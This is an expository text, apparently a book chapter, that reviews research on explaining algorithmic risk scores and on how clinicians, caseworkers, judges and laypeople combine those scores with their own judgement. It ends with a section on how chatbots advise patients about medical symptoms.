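Broniatowski (2021) draws a related distinction in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST. In his terms, an explanation describes the process that produced an output, while an *interpretation* relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. For example, if a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

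His medical example is a model that advises doctors on antibiotics for upper respiratory tract infections, which affect the nose, sinuses and throat. For one patient, it estimates a 5% to 10% chance that the illness is bacterial and recommends no antibiotics. An explanation would list the patient's symptoms and the weight the model gives to each, and show how the weights add up to that probability. An interpretation would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help this patient, that they may have unpleasant side effects, and that needless prescriptions make bacteria more resistant, which harms other people. A doctor can weigh those points against what she knows about the patient, and may still prescribe antibiotics if the patient is unusually vulnerable to bacterial infection.

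The interpretation is more useful to the doctor, but very little of it comes from the model. The model estimates only the chance of a bacterial illness. Somebody has to add that antibiotics don't cure viral illnesses, that they have side effects and that resistance matters, all of which is well-established medicine. For the follow-up programme, the equivalent would be "follow-up lowers this patient's risk from 60% to 57%, which is less than the 5 points we require". The hospital can display that only if it has estimated the effect and chosen the threshold.

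Another of Broniatowski's examples shows how easily people can turn an explanation of a score into advice. A model recommends that a landlord reject an applicant who has no rental history. Broniatowski says this gives the applicant something to act on, since she can establish one. That would presumably raise her score, but it might not make her any more likely to pay the rent.

Broniatowski thinks detailed explanations suit developers, who can use them to find faults, and that users without technical training will often find them confusing.

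### Explanations that match existing beliefs

Wan and colleagues studied a public employment agency in Europe that showed SHAP explanations to some of its counsellors. The counsellors assessed whether newly unemployed people had a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. They saw a model's assessment, kept it or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. The study ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. In three of them, chosen at random, counsellors also saw the six inputs that had contributed most to the model's assessment.

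The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their final assessments. They chose the seven inputs that best predicted those assessments, including age, receipt of a social integration subsidy, and whether the person's last contract had ended. They compared cases where at least four of these seven were among the model's top six inputs with cases where fewer were. The table shows how much more this overlap raised confidence at centres that displayed the explanation than at those that didn't.

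| Cases with four or more matching inputs, compared with cases with | Extra rise in confidence (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| No matches | 0.284 |
| At most one match | 0.078 |
| At most two matches | 0.028 |

So a counsellor who already thought older people struggle to find work would tend to feel surer of an assessment when the screen listed age as a reason. Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias and warn that it could distort decisions. If two people are equally likely to stay unemployed, the counsellor may give the only training place to the one whose explanation fits her beliefs.

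This is a reasonable worry, but the study measured confidence, not the quality of decisions. Two of the three effects are tiny. An experienced counsellor may also be right about age, in which case some extra confidence would be justified. The statistical test compared individual cases, although the researchers randomised only six job centres, so it probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Counsellors also gave their assessments after seeing the model's, so the beliefs inferred from those assessments may partly reflect the model's patterns.

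Wan and colleagues also point out that an explanation describes the algorithm, but people easily mistake it for a description of the world. If the screen lists "aged 56 or over", a counsellor may conclude that age keeps the person out of work. This would be a clear case of interpretation bias, though the experiment didn't test for it directly.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its inputs and its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, but every version gave the same predictions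 for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-input model, whose workings were hidden. Both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments, on average, if they had adopted the model's prices.

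The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the prediction, which was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see this on the screen corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among participants who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra figures distracted people from the apartment itself. The results fit this explanation, but the third experiment changed several things at once, and participants may also have stuck too closely to their earlier estimates. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so professionals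 might behave differently.

Other studies have reported that explanations make people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was much more accurate than the people it was helping in nearly all the studies of this kind they reviewed. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar limitation, because it included only cases where the advice was correct.

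Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted text from the review or a short argument for the answer. Participants earned more for correct answers, and on the reviews they could earn a bonus that was out of reach if they just copied the AI.

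On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that contributed most to the answer were right 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, people did about 5% better with an explanation when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

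Clinicians may not do much better than crowd workers. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians in 13 states judged whether patients' breathing failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease (summarised by AHRQ PSNet, 2024, a US government site on patient safety). According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased made clinicians significantly less accurate, even when they saw explanations.

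This result is striking because some of the faults were obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that a biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have recognised what the highlighted areas meant, or may have assumed that the model had found something they had missed.

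The review of medical imaging describes a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted parts of the scan. The gain from adding the highlights wasn't statistically significant.

In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), 62 online workers judged whether faces in photographs looked happy or angry. They saw only the parts of each face that mattered most to a model, according to one of three explanation methods, and could answer "I don't know". Guided backpropagation led to the most correct answers, but it also seems to have misled people most, since more of them tended to give the same wrong answer as the model.

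Since every participant saw explanations, the study compares three methods but can't show whether any of them is better than no explanation. Both findings may also have arisen because people who saw the guided backpropagation images chose "I don't know" less often. With only two emotions to choose from, people who guess more will be right more often, and when the model is wrong, any wrong guess will match the model's.

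### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. They measure *overreliance* as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. On their account, an explanation should reduce this share if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

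They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, the screen also highlighted the AI's route to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no noticeable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes (50 by 50). When the researchers replaced the highlighting with a long list of written directions, people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. When the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, people accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

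These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. Checking a feature contribution doesn't give that proof, since a nurse can confirm that her patient had five earlier admissions and the 60% could still be wrong. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas a real model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

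The difference between checking an answer and checking an account of the model explains much of the evidence. An explanation is most likely to help if it points to something in the case that the user can judge for herself. A radiologist might reject a diagnosis of a fracture if the software highlights a shadow that she recognises as a fold in the patient's gown. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied laypeople reading radiology reports. In some cases the AI and the unaided readers were both wrong, but readers switched to the right answer after they saw the explanation of the AI's answer. Jabbour's results show that even clinicians can't be relied on to use explanations to correct the AI's mistakes.

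### What users ask for

People who use scores at work often say they want explanations. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child welfare call screeners, who decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes how the researchers, working with a child welfare department in Colorado, watched screeners assess cases with and without a model's predictions. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Research exploring how to explain machine learning scores for child welfare screening* reports that the screeners particularly wanted a list of the risk and protective factors the model had considered.

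The researchers built a tool called Sibyl with four kinds of explanation, including SHAP contributions and a "what-if" display. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Sibyl* reports that contributions to the individual score were the most useful kind for screeners. This is understandable, since screeners already think about families in terms of risks and protections, but that habit also makes the list of contributions easy to misread. If the model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child, as in the hotline example from De-Arteaga and colleagues, a "risk factor" is something that makes removal more likely. It doesn't necessarily put the child in danger, and a screener who saw "previous referrals" on the list would still have to find out whether any of them were justified.

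People's preferences are also a poor guide to what improves their decisions. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when it included explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57% when they saw only its answer and confidence. The explanations didn't make people's judgments significantly more accurate.

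### Showing evidence or options instead of an answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs meant to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait to see an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose the software its nurses preferred might therefore choose the version they perform worse with.

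Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest gentler measures. The software could ask for the user's own estimate before it shows the model's, show the model's workings only on request, and warn users about unusual cases. Their experiments support the warning most directly. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had picked or invented them, and a hospital would need a reliable way to identify unusual patients.

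Another approach is to present the case for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting both the most positive and the most negative parts of a review, and also tested an adaptive version that did this only when the AI was unsure. As intended, the adaptive version made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low. It didn't significantly improve accuracy, possibly because people who doubted the AI still didn't know the right answer.

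A screen could also compare actions and leave the choice to the user. For a patient in group B, it might show a 30% risk of readmission without follow-up, a 15% risk with it, and the $500 cost of a place. It could also list facts that bear on whether follow-up would work for him, such as whether he has a phone and whether he has dropped out of the programme before. This helps the user decide whether to offer him a place, which a list of contributions to his risk does not. The hospital would have to estimate the effect of follow-up, and a nurse can't tell whether the 15% is right by looking at the patient, though she can ask him whether he would pick up the phone.

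## Combining the score with human judgement

A nurse can find out whether a patient will pick up the phone, which is information a readmission model usually lacks. Organisations often leave the decision to a person partly for this reason, and partly in the hope that the person will notice when the score is wrong. The evidence that people do notice is mixed, and is strongest where they have information that the model lacks.

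### What a person can add

Most obviously, people can add facts that the model lacks. For example, a nurse who knows that her group B patient lives alone can tell that the model's 30% is too low for him. In their trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information from outside the algorithm (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

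Staff may also know of options that aren't on the screen. A nurse might know that a heart clinic can see the patient on Thursday, or that his daughter is about to move in with him. A risk score gives no information about either, and even a good estimate of the effect of follow-up doesn't include the effects of other options.

Someone has to weigh the outcomes and take responsibility for the result. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, analysed real sentencing decisions and concluded that judges respond to how serious the crime is as well as to the chance of another arrest. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores. A judge may think that a young person deserves less blame, and a risk score can't settle whether that is right. Treating these sentences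 as forecasts leaves out that judgement and makes them look like errors.

### Four ways to go wrong

A person who can correct a score can also make it worse. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Earlier research suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on such systems too much.

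People can also reject a correct score. If ten patients each have a 30% risk of coming back, about three of them will. A nurse who remembers those three may decide that the model underestimates risk, even though a 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened.

A less familiar error is to count the same fact twice. Suppose a patient's score is 60% partly because he has heart failure. If the nurse raises it to 75% because of his heart failure, she adds a risk that the score already includes. If he also lives alone, she would be right to adjust for that, because the model doesn't use it. But the adjustment may need to be small. If the model uses age and missed appointments, and people who live alone tend to be older and miss more appointments, the score already reflects some of the added risk.

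The last error is selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's existing beliefs. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, so the pattern is hard to spot without comparing many cases.

### Are people and models more accurate together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

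On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When the task was to choose among fixed options, as it is in most decisions based on scores, the shortfall was 0.27.

The results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same type of display and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

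| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. If they are right, human review helps least where the model is much better than the reviewer, which is also where organisations have most reason to use a model.

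The average is less discouraging for a hospital than it sounds. It measures performance on a defined task, so it leaves out a person's knowledge of another programme and their ability to weigh the outcomes well. The better of the two is also a demanding comparison, because an organisation could only choose it by knowing in advance which one is better. Results also varied widely between experiments.

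Another possibility is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers told participants which answers were right in any condition. In those conditions, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, while in the others they tended to do slightly worse. The difference between the two sets of conditions was 0.34 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.69.

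The contrast was sharper in studies that also provided explanations. But none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for experiments.

One earlier experiment did vary feedback at random, and it made people worse.

### Can people tell when to trust the score?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people online to estimate the chance that a defendant would be arrested or miss court if released before trial, and another 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each participant saw short descriptions of 40 real people and earned more for accurate estimates. The researchers randomly varied whether and how participants saw a model's score.

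The table shows how far three versions closed the gap between people without a score and the model alone. At 0%, participants did no better than people without a score, and at 100% they would have matched the model.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| The score, with the description | 46% | 68% |
| The description first, then the score after they had made an estimate | 60% | 82% |
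| The score, then the true outcome after each estimate | 1% | 33% |

Feedback seems to have failed because a borrower either defaults or doesn't, so someone who correctly estimated a 30% risk sees "did not default" and may conclude that the right answer was 0%. After the first case, many participants began to give estimates near 0% or 100%. Feedback on bird identification doesn't have this problem, because a picture of a robin always shows a robin. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy feedback obstructs learning. A hospital that wants staff to learn from outcomes would probably do better to report them in batches, for example "of the last 50 patients you rated at about 30%, 14 came back", though this experiment didn't test that.

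Regardless of how the score was presented, participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the model's. Confident participants were no more accurate than others, and in two of the ten conditions with a score they were less accurate. Participants also generally did not rely on the score more when it was closer to the truth. Green and Chen conclude that human oversight can't be counted on to catch a model's errors.

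That conclusion is reasonable for laypeople with a short description, but the test was hard. Only participants in the feedback version learned the outcomes, so the rest had little basis for rating the model. The descriptions also contained almost nothing the model hadn't used. The defendant task added only race and gender, and the loan task added nothing, so nobody could be expected to know which borrowers with a 30% risk would default. Berger and colleagues cite Hullman and colleagues, who similarly argue that many experiments don't give even an ideal decision-maker enough information to find the right answer.

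The benefit of making an estimate first is uncertain too. Fogliato and colleagues also compared people who saw a score immediately with people who first recorded their own estimate, and found almost identical accuracy. The researchers had expected the score to act as an *anchor*, a starting point that people don't move far enough from. Instead, people who made their own estimate first ended up closer to the score. The median time per case was 10 seconds, so neither result is strong evidence of how a careful professional would behave.

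In the same study, participants often predicted that someone would be arrested again even though they put the chance well below 50%. After seeing the score, they moved their estimates towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. A hospital therefore can't infer its staff's decisions from their risk estimates, or the reverse.

### When people use the same score differently

An accurate score can still lead to unequal treatment if people give it more weight in some cases than in others. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people online to estimate the risk that defendants would be arrested or miss court before trial. Some randomly chosen participants saw only a description of each defendant, and the others also saw a model's score.

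The researchers measured the score's influence as the share of the gap between the average unaided estimate and the score that people moved across. If the unaided estimate was 30%, the score was 40% and people settled on 35%, the influence was 0.5. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, it influenced people about equally for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

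Participants also chose a figure above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Much of this gap may come from double counting. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, which the score already took into account, and Black defendants had longer records on average. After allowing for such differences, the researchers found no significant link between race and going above or below the score.

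The effect was smaller than the percentages suggest. A score higher than the unaided estimate raised people's estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference just short of statistical significance. Green and Chen found the pattern again in *The Principles and Limits*, but it was much weaker among people who made an estimate before they saw the score. Fogliato and colleagues could not reproduce it using Pennsylvania records and a model that included race.

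The concern seems to apply in courts as well as in online experiments. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that set a default recommendation based on a risk score. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, part of the wider racial gap also arose because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. An audit of individual judges could miss that part of the gap completely.

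Judges can respond to risk information differently depending on a defendant's class as well as race. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment with 340 judges and hypothetical cases. Risk information made prison more likely for a poor defendant and less likely for a rich one.

### When a score changes how people weigh risk

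A risk score is supposed to improve people's estimates of risk while leaving them to decide how much that risk matters. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a score also changes how much weight people give to risk. If it does, introducing a score changes policy without anyone deciding to do so.

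Decisions alone can't show why people decide differently after seeing scores. If they detain more defendants, they may believe that the defendants are more dangerous, or they may have become less willing to tolerate the same danger. Asking each person for both an estimate and a decision wouldn't solve the problem, because the question about risk might make people think more about risk.

Green and Chen therefore divided the tasks between different people. They recruited 2,140 American laypeople online and gave 1,040 of them cases about pretrial detention and 1,100 of them cases about government loans for home improvements. Instructions explained the competing aims, such as public safety and a defendant's liberty, or avoiding defaults and helping people on low incomes. Within each setting, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions:

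| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimate the risk* | 40 cases each, in steps of 10 points | The same |
| *Make the decision* | 30 cases each: detain or release, reject or approve | The same |

The score was a percentage and came with no recommendation. For each case, the researchers used the average estimate from the people in the top row as the *perceived risk* for the people below them. They compared decisions with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk. If the score had improved only the estimates, these decisions would have been the same.

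The scores improved the estimates. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. But people's decisions at the same perceived risk also changed.

In the detention setting, people became more sensitive to differences in risk when they saw a score. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one. A defendant with a perceived risk of 30% became 6.3 percentage points less likely to be detained, and one at 60% became 8.7 points more likely. In the loan setting, the score made people more cautious at nearly every level of perceived risk. At 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

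Participants didn't seem to notice. Those who saw scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the scores had changed people's estimates but not their weighing. The shift in weighing widened the gap between detention rates for Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, an increase of 1.9 points that the paper's summary reports as 1.9%. It also reduced detention rates by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants.

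The paper's figure for loans, an 8.3% reduction in aid, also needs care because it compares two simulated rejection rates. In the simulation, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, because people without a score greatly overestimated the risk of default. The change in weighing brought rejections back up to 23.2%, 8.3 percentage points above 14.9%. Among the actual participants, rejections rose only from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Applicants mainly missed out on the drop in rejections that the scores could have brought.

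A difference in incentives may also explain part of the loan result. People who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, but people who made decisions could not, so the decision-makers may have given the score less attention. If they did, their own estimates of the risk stayed higher than the method assumed, and some of what it counted as caution was neglect of the score. Incentives can't explain everything, since seeing a score did change who was detained.

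The participants were also laypeople, and their decisions had no effect on the defendants or borrowers. A judge has training, sees far more of the case and may have to defend her decision in public. Green and Chen accept that their results don't describe experts, but point out that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people, and that in some studies financial professionals show them more strongly. The experiment is a good reason for an agency to check for a shift in weighing before it introduces a score, but it isn't a good basis for predicting the size of the shift.

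### Wrong scores in real use

The best evidence for letting people override a score comes from an accident with a tool that Allegheny County introduced at its child abuse hotline in August 2016. The tool was meant to help call workers decide which reports to investigate. For each child, it estimated the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home and the risk that someone would report a concern about the child again. The screen showed the family's highest score, from 1 to 20. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the case "mandatory", although a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

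Some of the tool's database queries then wrongly returned zeros, so some scores left out parts of a family's history. The errors were often small, but some moved cases into or out of the mandatory group. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, all of which workers were free to investigate or not.

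Workers took the tool into account but didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory on the recalculated scores before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards. They overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw, and 43% of the labels that the correct score would not have triggered.

They did even better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have been marked for mandatory investigation had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score was displayed. Social workers' later visits support these choices. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared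 with 15% of the others.

This strongly supports discretion, because an automatic rule would have triggered an investigation of every wrongly labelled family. It also fits the pattern in the experiments, since the workers had heard the call and could look up the history that the tool had missed, while the online participants had little beyond the model's inputs. The workers had also learned the job before they had the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start afterwards will be as good at it.

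This result has several limits. Workers still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with about 45% of cases in general. They were not clearly better at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate, and it sometimes reflects facts that changed after the call. Most importantly, people with access to the data can catch missing data. If the error had been in how the model used the history, looking at the history might not have helped them.

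Lee and colleagues studied a different kind of error, using a randomised field experiment at a selective American university. Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

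A more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed substantially. That is reassuring for applicants, who didn't lose a place because of an arbitrary choice between models. But the choice of model may have had little effect because the officers hardly used the score. The experiment can't show whether their decisions were better than the scores, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. The university also told officers to treat the score as a rough signal and never used it as a cutoff, so the result may not apply where a high score triggers a default decision.

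### When to override a score

A reasonable procedure starts with the person making her own judgement before she sees the score. In the two experiments that compared this with showing the score first, judging first improved accuracy in one and made almost no difference in the other. It also creates a record of what she thought on her own. It takes extra time, so staff on a busy ward might reserve it for cases near the threshold, where a different estimate is most likely to change the decision.

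Staff then need to know which inputs the model uses. Without that list, a nurse can't tell a new fact from one that the score already includes. Here is how the hospital might treat five things she could notice:

| What the nurse knows | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Three of the five earlier admissions belong to another patient | Correct the record and run the model again |
| He has heart failure, which the model uses | Leave the score alone |
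| He lives alone, which the model doesn't use | Adjust the risk, and check whether follow-up would help him more or less |
| He has no phone | Override the offer of phone calls and look for another kind of help |
| She thinks the sickest patients should always come first | Raise it with whoever sets the threshold |

The last case is different because it concerns every patient, and the hospital needs one threshold for all of them. The hospital should still allow exceptions for a particular patient's wishes.

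Overrides also need to be right fairly often to be worth making. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients in group B have no phone and get nothing from the programme. The 30 readmissions it prevents must all come from the other 180. At $10,000 per readmission, follow-up is worth about $1,667 per patient in that group. Refusing a place to a patient with no phone saves $500. Refusing a place to one of the other 180 saves $500 but loses $1,667, a net loss of $1,167. Overrides therefore pay for themselves only if at least 70% of them are right. A nurse who asks whether patients have a phone will easily reach that figure, but one who relies on a feeling that a patient "won't engage" may not.

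Still, a hospital shouldn't accept only reasons from a fixed list. A call worker may hear something in a caller's voice that she can't put into a category, and such cues may have helped the workers in Allegheny County. The hospital would do better to let staff choose "other" and explain why in a sentence, then check later how those cases turned out.

An agency that requires extra approval for some decisions should consider which mistakes the requirement discourages. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. That makes sense if a missed case of abuse is much worse than a needless investigation, but it pushes workers towards investigating families whose scores are mistakenly high. Requiring a human check isn't enough by itself. Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that human monitors were less likely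 to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

For each case, the hospital should record:

- the nurse's first estimate or decision, if she made one
- the score she saw and the version of the model that produced it
- the final decision, and who made it
- the reason for any override, including the fact behind it and how she knew it
- what happened to the patient.

It should also keep this record for cases where staff agreed with the recommendation, because selective adherence shows up only when cases are compared. Suppose half of group B's patients come from one district and half from another, and staff refuse places to 10 of the first 100 and 30 of the second 100. All 40 refusals might have plausible notes. If there was no good reason for the extra 20, they would lead to about three more readmissions, all in the second district.

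The reasons also help the people who run the model and the programme. If "no phone" appears every week, the hospital can add a question about phones to the discharge form or start visiting those patients at home.

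## Taking advice from a language model

A nurse who disagrees with a readmission score can at least see it as a separate number, but a discharged patient who asks a chatbot what to do gets an answer in prose. Chatbots run on *language models*, programs that have learned to write text by training on large amounts of it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

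### One answer, taken apart

Suppose a man came home three days ago after treatment for heart failure. He types that his ankles are more swollen than yesterday and that he gets breathless on the stairs, and asks whether he should go back to hospital. The chatbot replies: "These symptoms often mean that fluid is building up again. This is probably not an emergency, so you don't need to go back tonight. Call your clinic in the morning." (The reply is invented and isn't medical advice.)

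It reads as a single piece of medical knowledge, but it contains four different kinds of statement.

| Words in the reply | What they are | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| "often mean that fluid is building up" | A general medical claim | Research on patients like him |
| "probably not an emergency" | A forecast about him, with no number | What he typed, and what he left out |
| "you don't need to go back tonight" | A value judgement | How he weighs a risk against a night in the emergency department |
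| "Call your clinic in the morning" | A recommendation | All of the above, and whether the clinic is open |

The reply leaves out what going back tonight would achieve. Suppose that 5 in 100 men in his position would get dangerously worse overnight at home, and 1 in 100 would if they went back. Going back would then prevent one dangerous night for every 25 trips. A man who lives alone might think that well worth it, while one who has just spent a month on a ward and has his daughter staying with him might not. Both men get the same answer, "You don't need to", and neither can see that it involved a value judgement.

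*Owning Decisions* notes that a recommendation, like a cutoff, rests on value judgements. These can differ a lot between models. Hua and colleagues gave 269 descriptions of symptoms, some deliberately incomplete, to 11 models. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the replies by the action recommended: give more information, look after yourself, see a professional, or get urgent care. They ran every model twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Here are the results for two of the models.

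| | Failed to recommend professional care when it was needed | Recommended professional care when it wasn't needed, or before asking enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no instruction | 23.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short instruction | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini Pro, no instruction | 78.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini Pro, short instruction | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Some of the gap between the models may come from differences in ability, or from the limit on reply length, which could have cut off advice near the end of a reply. But a patient who switches from one chatbot to the other also seems to get advice based on a very different threshold for seeing a doctor. The short instruction moved the threshold too, although it didn't cover how to weigh a missed illness against an unnecessary appointment.

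### What people tell the model

A hospital's readmission model reads the patient's record. A chatbot often has only what the user types.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a web search or their own knowledge.

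| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

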